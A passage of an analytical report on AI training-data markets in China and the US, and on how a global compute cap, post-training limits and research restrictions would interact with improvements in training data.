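The market grew quickly over the next six months. According to *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026), a November investigation on the Chinese business site Huxiu (虎嗅网), UniPat, a data company less than a year old, was reportedly negotiating to raise about $300 million at a valuation of $2.5 billion. Alibaba was said to be leading the investment, with Tencent taking part. Revenue was much smaller than such valuations suggest. In September, Osawa reported in *Why China's Answer to Surge AI Got a $1 Billion Valuation* that a Chinese data start-up had been valued at $1 billion on $30 million in orders, about a twentieth of Mercor's revenue for half a year.

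Labs were paying high prices for some data. Huxiu reports that one record of how a user worked through a task could cost 1,000 to 3,000 yuan ($150 to $440), and a complete record of a piece of office work about 10,000 yuan. Ten thousand of the cheaper records would cost $1.5 million to $4.4 million. The same money would buy roughly 50 to 140 H100 chips at about $31,000 each, the 2025 price that Scher and colleagues used. An American lab can buy either, but a Chinese lab cannot lawfully import the chips, so it has a reason to accept a higher price for data.

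However, the largest Chinese companies, ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba, expanded their outside data purchases the most in 2026. ByteDance merged several purchasing and quality-control teams into one top-level department, and Tencent put its data department under Yao Shunyu, a researcher who has called data the most important area of competition in the next phase of AI. A data supplier told Huxiu that DeepSeek had created dedicated data-purchasing jobs, that Moonshot rarely bought outside data and that MiniMax had only recently begun to set up a purchasing process.

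The accounts of Moonshot are hard to reconcile. In January, Kourabi and Patel wrote that they believed Surge was selling to Moonshot and Z.ai, and that access to RL environments had played a huge part in improving Kimi K2 Thinking and GLM-4.6. Moonshot may have bought a few important datasets and made the rest, or it may have bought less later. Neither account gives an amount.

The American data supplier Mercor plans to open an office in Asia in 2027 and wants Chinese model developers as customers, according to Osawa's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows*.

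The timing of the boom in Chinese data companies fits imitation of American labs better than a response to chip controls. The controls began in 2022, while the boom came in 2026, which Huxiu estimates was six months to a year after the American one. But labs had little use for RL environments until the development of reasoning models showed how to train on them, so even a lab that badly needed to save compute would not have bought many in 2022.

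### What job postings can and can't show

Epoch AI has studied job postings on both sides of the chip controls, but neither study counts data roles. *What we learned from 1,604 Chinese AI job postings* (Wu, Denain and Ho, 2026) covers six companies: DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot, Z.ai, ByteDance and Alibaba. It compares their work in eight product areas, including coding, robotics and voice, but not data. The postings also come from June 2026, so they can't show how hiring changed after the controls.

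Chinese AI companies have been recruiting people to relieve the chip shortage itself. Moonshot advertised for staff to obtain cloud computing and data centres, MiniMax for engineers to help build its own data centres, and DeepSeek for someone to work at a data centre in Inner Mongolia. ByteDance favoured applicants who could adapt AI software to Chinese chips. A count of data roles would need to be compared with this hiring, because a lab short of compute can respond by seeking more.

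The earlier study, *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?* (Denain and Hutcheson, 2026), covered American companies and Google DeepMind. In March 2026, it found that research made up 12% of open roles at Anthropic and 7% at OpenAI, and that sales and related work was the largest category at both. It gives examples of data hiring but not data's overall share of open roles. Anthropic had a team for building environments and managing the companies that supply them, and another for creating realistic settings in which agents work on long tasks. OpenAI was hiring researchers to develop training with simulators and synthetic feedback. xAI had 27 open human-data roles, which suggests that it prefers to keep labelling in-house.

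xAI's example matters because it has plenty of chips. In-house labelling at ByteDance or Alibaba is therefore not in itself a sign of scarcity. Individual postings are no better as evidence, because labs of both kinds advertise similar jobs. DeepSeek's data buyers have a counterpart in Anthropic's *Data Operations Manager* posting, for someone to plan data work with researchers and manage suppliers.

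The number of open roles also doesn't measure existing staff. As Denain and Hutcheson point out, twenty openings could be for a large team that is growing or for one that doesn't exist yet, and one posting might lead to ten hires or none. A company that moves its current researchers into data work may not advertise any roles.

### What researchers work on when chips are short

People familiar with DeepSeek told Huxiu that 90% of its researchers do work related to data and only a small number study algorithms. According to the article, when a group at one of the Chinese developers is waiting for its turn to use chips and has nothing else to do, its members can all help label data.

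Another reason for the emphasis on data, an algorithm researcher told Huxiu, is that inventing a new algorithm and proving it works takes more effort, time and money now that models are so large, while good data from real work brings results sooner. If so, a chip shortage would discourage research on algorithms more than research on data, at least data that people can make without many experiments.

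The 90% figure needs caution because it comes from unnamed people and covers only one company, and "related to data" could include almost anyone who prepares a training run. There is no earlier figure to show a change and no equivalent for an American lab. The figure also seems hard to reconcile with DeepSeek's publications, which contain much new work on architecture, although a small group could have produced it.

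Interconnected (2026), a newsletter by another member of Lambert's tour, reports that some Chinese labs divide their chips 3:1:1 among research, pretraining and post-training, which gives research 60% of the total. Others said research got about half. The newsletter's explanation is that labs with few chips can't risk getting a large training run wrong, so they test ideas on a smaller scale first. Some of those experiments must concern data, but the split doesn't show how many.

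Chinese labs also have far fewer chips per researcher. When the visitors told one group roughly how many OpenAI has, the researchers were astonished. A lab with so few chips per researcher has a reason to give people work that needs little computing, such as writing tasks and checking examples.

But scarcity can also lead researchers to go where the compute is. Interconnected reports that Chinese universities lack the chips for ambitious research on language models, so professors place doctoral students inside AI labs for a year or two. The students get to use the labs' chips and data, and the universities share credit for the resulting papers. Jin and colleagues found a shift toward model compression, which suggests that researchers who stay outside the labs on smaller budgets don't necessarily turn to data either.

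Chinese labs may also do some of their data work because their staff are young. Lambert thinks the students who do much of the work at these labs are more willing than American researchers to take on unglamorous tasks that improve the final model. Wu and colleagues found that technical jobs at Chinese labs required an average of 1.6 years' experience, compared with 5.5 years at American labs. A lab with many capable junior researchers might have them build data even if it had all the chips it wanted.

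### Beijing's plan for national datasets

The Chinese government is also investing in data, but its stated reason is a data shortage. In June 2026, China's National Data Administration announced a plan to build validated training datasets by 2028, according to *China's new AI bottleneck isn't chips* (Stan, 2026). The datasets will cover manufacturing, energy, healthcare, finance, agriculture, self-driving vehicles and robots.

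Chinese makes up 1.3% of web content, while English makes up nearly half. Large platforms such as WeChat and Douyin do not share their data with outside developers, and some publishers have begun to forbid AI training on their work. Yu Xiaohui, who heads a state-backed research institute, said competition in AI depends on the supply of high-quality data as well as models and computing power.

More chips would not solve this problem and would probably make it worse, because larger training runs use up good text faster. Chinese models can learn from English text, but that does little for a model meant to run a Chinese factory or hospital. Officials who expect chips to stay scarce may think better data would partly make up for the shortage, but Stan does not report that motive. The plan is therefore weak evidence of a response to export controls.

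### Does data spending follow money, or is the Chinese shift hidden?

One explanation for the spending pattern is that data and compute are complements, so more of one makes the other more valuable. An RL environment is useful only if a lab has enough chips to let its model attempt the tasks many times, and harder tasks require more attempts. Labs must also test the data they buy, and those without spare chips can do less testing. Huxiu reports that Chinese developers have begun to run ablations on purchased data and to blacklist suppliers whose data turns out to be disorganised.

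Kourabi and Patel reason the same way when they predict that good Chinese data companies would greatly speed up the country's use of reinforcement learning, "compute permitting". In January 2026 they estimated that Alibaba's Qwen team was using only about 5% as much compute for post-training as for pretraining. But a small share does not necessarily indicate scarcity, because they thought Google, which had plenty of chips, had used an even smaller share for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

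Spending by company fits this explanation fairly well. American labs have the most chips and spend the most on data. Within China, ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba have increased their purchases, while Moonshot buys little. Since large companies have more money as well as more chips, we can't tell from this comparison which of the two matters. Moonshot is valued at about $50 billion and isn't obviously short of money, so its preference for making its own data must have some other cause.

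Suppliers' revenue also covers only some kinds of data. Surge and Mercor mainly sell material for post-training, which a lab needs compute to use. The evidence that data can replace compute is strongest for filtering and rewriting web text for pretraining, and labs mostly do that work with their own researchers and chips. A lab could shift heavily toward that work without buying anything from a data company.

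The other explanation is that Chinese labs have shifted toward data, but the spending appears in their accounts as salaries. Suppose a lab has 300 researchers who each cost $200,000 a year and spend half their time on data. That is $30 million of data work a year, as much as the total orders of the start-up valued at $1 billion. Purchases alone could therefore greatly understate a Chinese lab's effort. But matching an American lab that spends $300 million a year on environments would take 1,500 such researchers working full time on data. Lower Chinese wages would narrow the gap in work done, but probably not close it.

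Lambert's account and the claims about DeepSeek support the view that much of the work is hidden in this way, but they give less support to the view that chip scarcity led labs to do it in-house. Lambert connects in-house data work with a wider habit among Chinese technology companies of building what American companies would buy. Even the delivery company Meituan builds its own language models. Poor suppliers gave the labs another reason to do the work themselves. Only the reports of researchers labelling data while they wait for chips tie the work directly to the shortage, and they do not show how many hours it takes.

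As the Chinese data industry grew in 2026, ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba bought more from it, which suggests that poor suppliers had been a large part of the reason they worked in-house. If the chip shortage had been the main reason, better suppliers should have made little difference. This conclusion is less certain for smaller labs such as Moonshot, which have fewer chips and have not made the same change.

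## How large would the shift be under a global cap, and could rules contain it?

A global cap would probably push developers toward improving data more strongly than export controls have, because it would leave them fewer ways to get more compute. If data kept improving at its past rate, it would make up for a tenfold cut in compute in five to six years. All software improvements together would do so in about two years, so rules aimed only at data would not affect most software progress.

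### How a global cap differs from export controls

Miotti (2023) drafted an early version of a global cap in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*. Such a cap would affect data work differently than export controls do in four main ways.

A global cap would end the supply of ever-stronger American models for Chinese labs to train on, which would reduce what those labs could achieve with data. Lifland and colleagues also point out that if American companies slowed down, Chinese companies would have worse algorithms and models to steal.

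A global cap would also prevent developers from renting chips abroad, which would increase the pressure to save computing power in every way, including by using better data. Some chips would still escape the cap. Barnett (2026) warns in *The Closing Window* that governments expecting a ban might stockpile chips beforehand and might refuse to let inspectors into military data centres.

A global cap would cover the richest labs. A tenth of what OpenAI paid Microsoft in 2025 is about $1.7 billion, nearly as much as Mercor was earning from all its customers in mid-2026. OpenAI would still need much of its compute to serve customers, but a lab that could no longer buy larger training runs would have money to spend on data instead. This is a reason to expect a larger shift than Chinese labs have made.

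Finally, existing models would remain available as teachers. Barnett's proposed rules would let companies keep running these models, since the models are not yet catastrophically dangerous. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), a short account of the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, developers had trained about 30 models with more than 10²⁵ FLOP by 2025. Capped developers could use all of these to teach their own models until their own models caught up.

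Labs would also still have their chips. Hugging Face's figures for FinePhrase imply that an H100 generating synthetic text performs roughly 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP an hour. At that rate, 10,000 H100s could use about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP generating data in a month, three times the largest training run that Scher and colleagues would allow. A cap that covered only training runs could therefore leave labs with a lot of compute and few better uses for it than making data.

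### A projection

If an improvement multiplies effective compute by g each year, the time it takes to gain a factor of ten is

t = ln 10 / ln g

A tenfold gain would take 5.6 years at Patel and Han's estimate for data alone (1.51× a year) and 2.1 years at the lowest central estimate for all software progress (3× a year).

If a cap led labs to put more effort into data, and this raised the rate of improvement by half in logarithmic terms, the yearly gain would rise from 1.51× to 1.51^1.5, or 1.86×. A tenfold gain would then take 3.7 years instead of 5.6. The increase of one half is an assumption, since nobody has measured how much faster data improves when labs work harder on it. If the rate rose with the square root of effort, labs would need 2.25 times as much effort to achieve that increase.

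| Assumption | Gain per year | Years to gain 10× |
|---|---|---|
| Data at its past rate | 1.51× | 5.6 |
| Data, with half the past gain in larger models | 1.35× | 7.7 |
| Data, with the rate halving every three years | 1.51× at first | Never (levels off at 6×) |
| Data, with extra effort | 1.86× | 3.7 |
| Data, with extra effort and the rate halving every three years | 1.86× at first | 8.5 |
| Data, with extra effort and AI speeding up research 1.7× | 2.9× | 2.2 |
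| All software at 3× a year | 3× | 2.1 |
| All software, with AI speeding up research 1.7× | 6.5× | 1.2 |

The extra effort on data has to be taken from other work. If the 3× figure consists of 1.51× from data and about 2× from everything else, and the shift slows everything else by a quarter in logarithmic terms, a tenfold total gain takes 2.0 years instead of 2.1. A large move into data could therefore make little difference to how fast a cap loses its effect.

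Data may well improve more slowly than in the past. The 1.51× rate comes from filtering a finite stock of web text for very small models, which gain most from strict selection. If the same six years of progress had yielded 6× in larger models instead of 12×, the rate would be 1.35× a year. The table also includes a case where the logarithmic rate halves every three years. This case is only an illustration, but with such diminishing returns, data alone might never make up for a tenfold cut.

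AI systems that do research have the opposite effect. In *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), AI models and human experts designed experiments for eight AI research problems, including pretraining data curation, and a separate AI agent wrote and ran the code. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as compute-efficient as the best human attempt on each problem, with a 95% range of 1.15 to 4.37. It also cost about one thirtieth as much per run as the experts.

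A cap would hardly restrict experiments of this size. Each attempt used one H100 for at most 40 hours, or roughly 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, so even a budget of 10²¹ FLOP a month would allow about 25 attempts. But Jaffe and Sherburn chose problems with quick feedback and easily checked answers, which much data research lacks. While the models' efficiency has recently doubled every three months, the quality of their final results has doubled only every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration. The models mostly reach a good result sooner, which helps a lab short of compute but doesn't remove the limit on how good its data can get.

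*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) is the source for the speed-up in the table and draws on an estimate by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR estimated that Anthropic is progressing at about twice its historical rate, said it would not be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues infer that AI makes progress 1.7 times as fast. Anthropic has far more compute than a strictly capped lab would, so the rows that use this figure probably overstate how fast such a lab would progress.

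### Strict and loose caps

A strict cap of 10²⁴ FLOP would limit training runs to about one five-hundredth the size of today's largest. A developer would need a 500-fold gain in efficiency to match what those runs can produce with current methods. Data improvements would take 15 years to provide that gain at their past rate, or 10 years with the extra effort. All software improvements together, at 3× a year, would take 5.7 years. If distillation from existing models gave a one-time fourfold saving, the 5.7 years would fall to 4.4.

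New models would therefore remain weaker than the best existing ones for years. The more immediate risk under a strict cap is that developers use better data to improve their existing models. To address this, Scher and colleagues propose a separate limit of 10²³ FLOP on post-training, which also covers any further training of models that predate the agreement.

That limit would block some of the largest known gains. Epoch AI reports that reinforcement learning raised the score of DeepSeek's R1-Zero, an experimental forerunner of R1, from 10% to 71% on a mathematics competition, using a fifth as much compute as pretraining its base model. Based on the figures for DeepSeek-V3, the reinforcement learning took about 6.6 × 10²³ FLOP, more than six times the limit. Fine-tuning on chosen examples takes much less compute. For a model with 50 billion active parameters, training on 100 billion tokens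 takes 3 × 10²² FLOP, so a lab could still fine-tune an existing model on a large set of new examples if inspectors approved the run.

Under a loose cap, set near the size of today's largest runs, every improvement in data or algorithms would take developers past today's best models rather than help them catch up. Developers would gain less from strict filtering than under a tight cap, but they would have enough compute for large-scale reinforcement learning and could use powerful models to write data. Testing would also be easy, since 1% of the loose cap is five times the compute of the largest run allowed under the tight cap.

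A loose cap would still slow progress. If training compute grows about 4.1-fold a year and software gains add another 3-fold, effective compute grows about 12-fold a year, or tenfold in 11 months. If training compute stopped growing, software gains alone would take 2.1 years to produce the same tenfold increase.

### Anthropic's delay

In late 2026 Anthropic voluntarily delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve its security and the quality of its alignment (how well a model's behaviour matches what its developers intend), as Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* for slowing AI development without stopping it. He called the delay "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

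The delay may have slowed progress very little because other research continued. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, cites a model by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, which estimates that dangerous capabilities would arrive a median of only two to three days later. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect. If it's roughly right, the lab would lose about 5–7% of the 42 days, because it could keep improving its methods and apply them when pretraining began.

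*The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports Anthropic's warning that a longer limit on pretraining would encourage labs to get more out of reinforcement learning and give them time to find better ways to train. Both responses could involve data, since labs would need more tasks for their models to practise on.

There are no public details about how Anthropic used its staff and chips during the delay. StanislavKrym (2026) posted Amodei's announcement on LessWrong in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, and one commenter asked whether the company would simply use the time and compute for post-training. Another understood the essay to say that Anthropic was moving a significant number of researchers from improving capabilities to safety. The delay is therefore weak evidence about whether limits shift research toward data. It shows more clearly that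 a limit on one stage of training can leave most research untouched.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed limiting a model's perplexity, a measure derived from its loss. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, support the idea as one part of a larger set of rules. Unlike a FLOP cap, a perplexity limit would account for better pretraining data whenever that data made the model better at predicting text. But Pachocki acknowledges that it would not cover advances outside pretraining. Lorica notes that GPT-4o and OpenAI's later reasoning model o3 had about the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Larsen and colleagues add that developers could game the measure. For example, a model that never used the letter Z would predict ordinary text badly but could still be extremely capable.

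### Lowering the cap over time

The simplest response to better data is to lower the cap as models become more efficient. If software improves threefold a year, a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP would have to fall to about 10²³ after two years and 10²² after four to keep the best permitted models from becoming more capable. If only data improved, at 1.51× a year, the cap would not have to reach 10²² for more than 11 years.

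Under the agreement Scher and colleagues propose, the head of its technical body could lower a threshold immediately in an emergency. The change would last thirty days, and extending it would require the approval of both the United States and China. Inspectors could also test new models trained with between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP to see how fast capabilities were rising at a given level of compute.

The main objection is that the hardware limit would have to fall too. With progress of 3× a year, the limit of 16 H100s for unmonitored sites would have to shrink to one H100 in two and a half years. MIRI puts an H100 at 3 to 10 times the capacity of most consumer computers, so the limit would cover ordinary home machines within about five years. If only data improved, reaching that point would take 9 to 12 years. Barnett cites estimates of software progress as high as 60× a year, which would cut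 the limit from 16 H100s to one in eight months. He concludes that unchecked progress would probably make it infeasible at some point to control AI through compute.

Scher and Thiergart (2024) warn in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that governments might also spread a forbidden training run across many small sites, so inspectors may have to monitor even fairly small data centres.

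### Counting the compute behind synthetic data

Regulators could instead count the compute that developers use to generate training data, as the EU AI Act does. This would put phi-4 just over Scher and colleagues' cap. Its pretraining alone fell within the cap, but adding the estimated 25% for its synthetic data would bring the total to 1.03 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

In their draft, Scher and colleagues define a training run as a process that adjusts a model's parameters, so the compute a finished model uses to write text does not count toward the cap. They rely on inspection to control synthetic data. Developers planning a run above 10²² FLOP would have to show inspectors all their training data and code, and could use only methods on an approved list. Data curation and data generation are among the methods the list could cover.

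The compute used to generate synthetic data is difficult to count. A developer may discard most of what a model writes, but the compute used to write it should still count if the aim is to measure the total. Public datasets are harder to account for. If a dataset took 10²³ FLOP to generate and a hundred developers used it, attributing the full amount to each would count the same compute a hundred times, but dividing it equally would add a negligible 10²¹ FLOP to each developer's total. Epoch AI notes similar gaps for reward models, which grade another model's answers during reinforcement learning, and for models that filter data.

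Even a complete count of the computing used to generate data would restrict only some kinds of data. A 1-billion-parameter model could write 500 billion tokens with about 10²¹ FLOP, a thousandth of the strict cap, and small models do well at rephrasing web pages. People can also write tasks without a model. The count would mainly restrict long reasoning examples from large models, especially when developers generate many and keep only a few. It would push labs toward human experts and small models, which might change the kind of data they make more than the amount.

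Inspectors would also struggle to verify the figures. A model writing training examples performs the same operations as one answering customers, so inspectors may not be able to tell them apart by monitoring the chips. They would have a better chance if they could examine the training data, but only for training runs large enough to need approval.

### Restricting research

Scher and colleagues would also restrict research, including work on methods that would "dramatically reduce the computational resources required" to develop general-purpose AI. The agreement's technical body would divide restricted research into a controlled category, which governments would monitor, and a prohibited category. A powerful new way to select or write training data could fall into either category. Research for particular uses, such as medical diagnosis, would stay legal if it didn't advance general abilities.

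Barnett thinks governments would probably need some restrictions on research if they wanted to hold AI back for more than a few months. To enforce such restrictions, Scher and colleagues suggest interviewing researchers, tracking where they work, placing auditors in high-risk organisations and protecting whistleblowers. They estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff and that only hundreds are critical to the most advanced work.

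Those numbers are less reassuring for data than for algorithms. Companies such as Mercor and Surge AI recruit many outside specialists, and a doctor writing difficult medical questions may not know whether those questions will train a narrow diagnostic tool or a general model. Barnett's earlier count of past innovations suggests that labs could also develop many new methods in training runs too small to need approval.

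The approved list would help with large runs, because developers could not openly use banned data methods in them. But a method for selecting text leaves few traces in the selected text, so a developer could filter a dataset in secret and present the result as an ordinary collection of web pages. Inspectors could ask how the developer made the dataset, but they might need to repeat the filtering to check the answer.

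The restrictions would weaken further if AI systems could automate AI research. Barnett warns that interviews and employment records, which cover only people, would then be far less effective. *TasteVal* suggests that existing models can already design useful experiments on small budgets, including experiments on data.

Another objection is that safety research uses the same data methods. A classifier that finds educational web pages could be adapted to find instructions for making weapons, so that developers can remove them before training. Synthetic conversations can teach a model to refuse dangerous requests as well as to solve harder problems. Jaffe and Sherburn's research tasks include curating pretraining data and training models to resist hostile prompts, and the same AI models worked on both. A ban on all data research would cover much of this safety work, though the overlap doesn't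 prove that the ban would stop it.

Scher and colleagues would allow exceptions for safety evaluations and other activities that officials judge safe. Exceptions based on purpose would protect more safety work than a list of permitted techniques, but they would also be easier to abuse. A lab could develop a better filter for a safety project and later use it to make a more capable model.

### Accepting some progress

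Governments might decide that a cap is worthwhile even if better data slowly erodes it. With overall efficiency gains of 3× a year, new models under a strict cap would take more than five years to match what today's largest runs can produce. If only data improved, they would take well over a decade.

In a November 2026 post, Dean and Larsen make a similar case for limiting how companies divide their compute. They roughly estimate that an intelligence explosion (a rapid, self-reinforcing acceleration of AI research by AI) would be delayed by a year if companies could use at most 15% of their compute to improve capabilities from January 2027. They think a year is probably not enough to prevent an AI takeover, and want governments to use it to agree on something more durable. Because their limit covers data experiments and data generation, labs could not escape it by switching to data that takes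 a lot of compute to make, though they could still hire more people to write data.

The objection to accepting some progress is that nobody knows how much is safe. Barnett argues that governments may recognise a dangerous threshold only after developers have crossed it, and considers continued algorithmic progress almost impossible to reverse. Data gains would also accumulate under the cap. If governments lifted it after five years, labs could immediately use five years of better filters, tasks and synthetic text in much larger training runs, so part of the delay would disappear unless governments raised the cap gradually.
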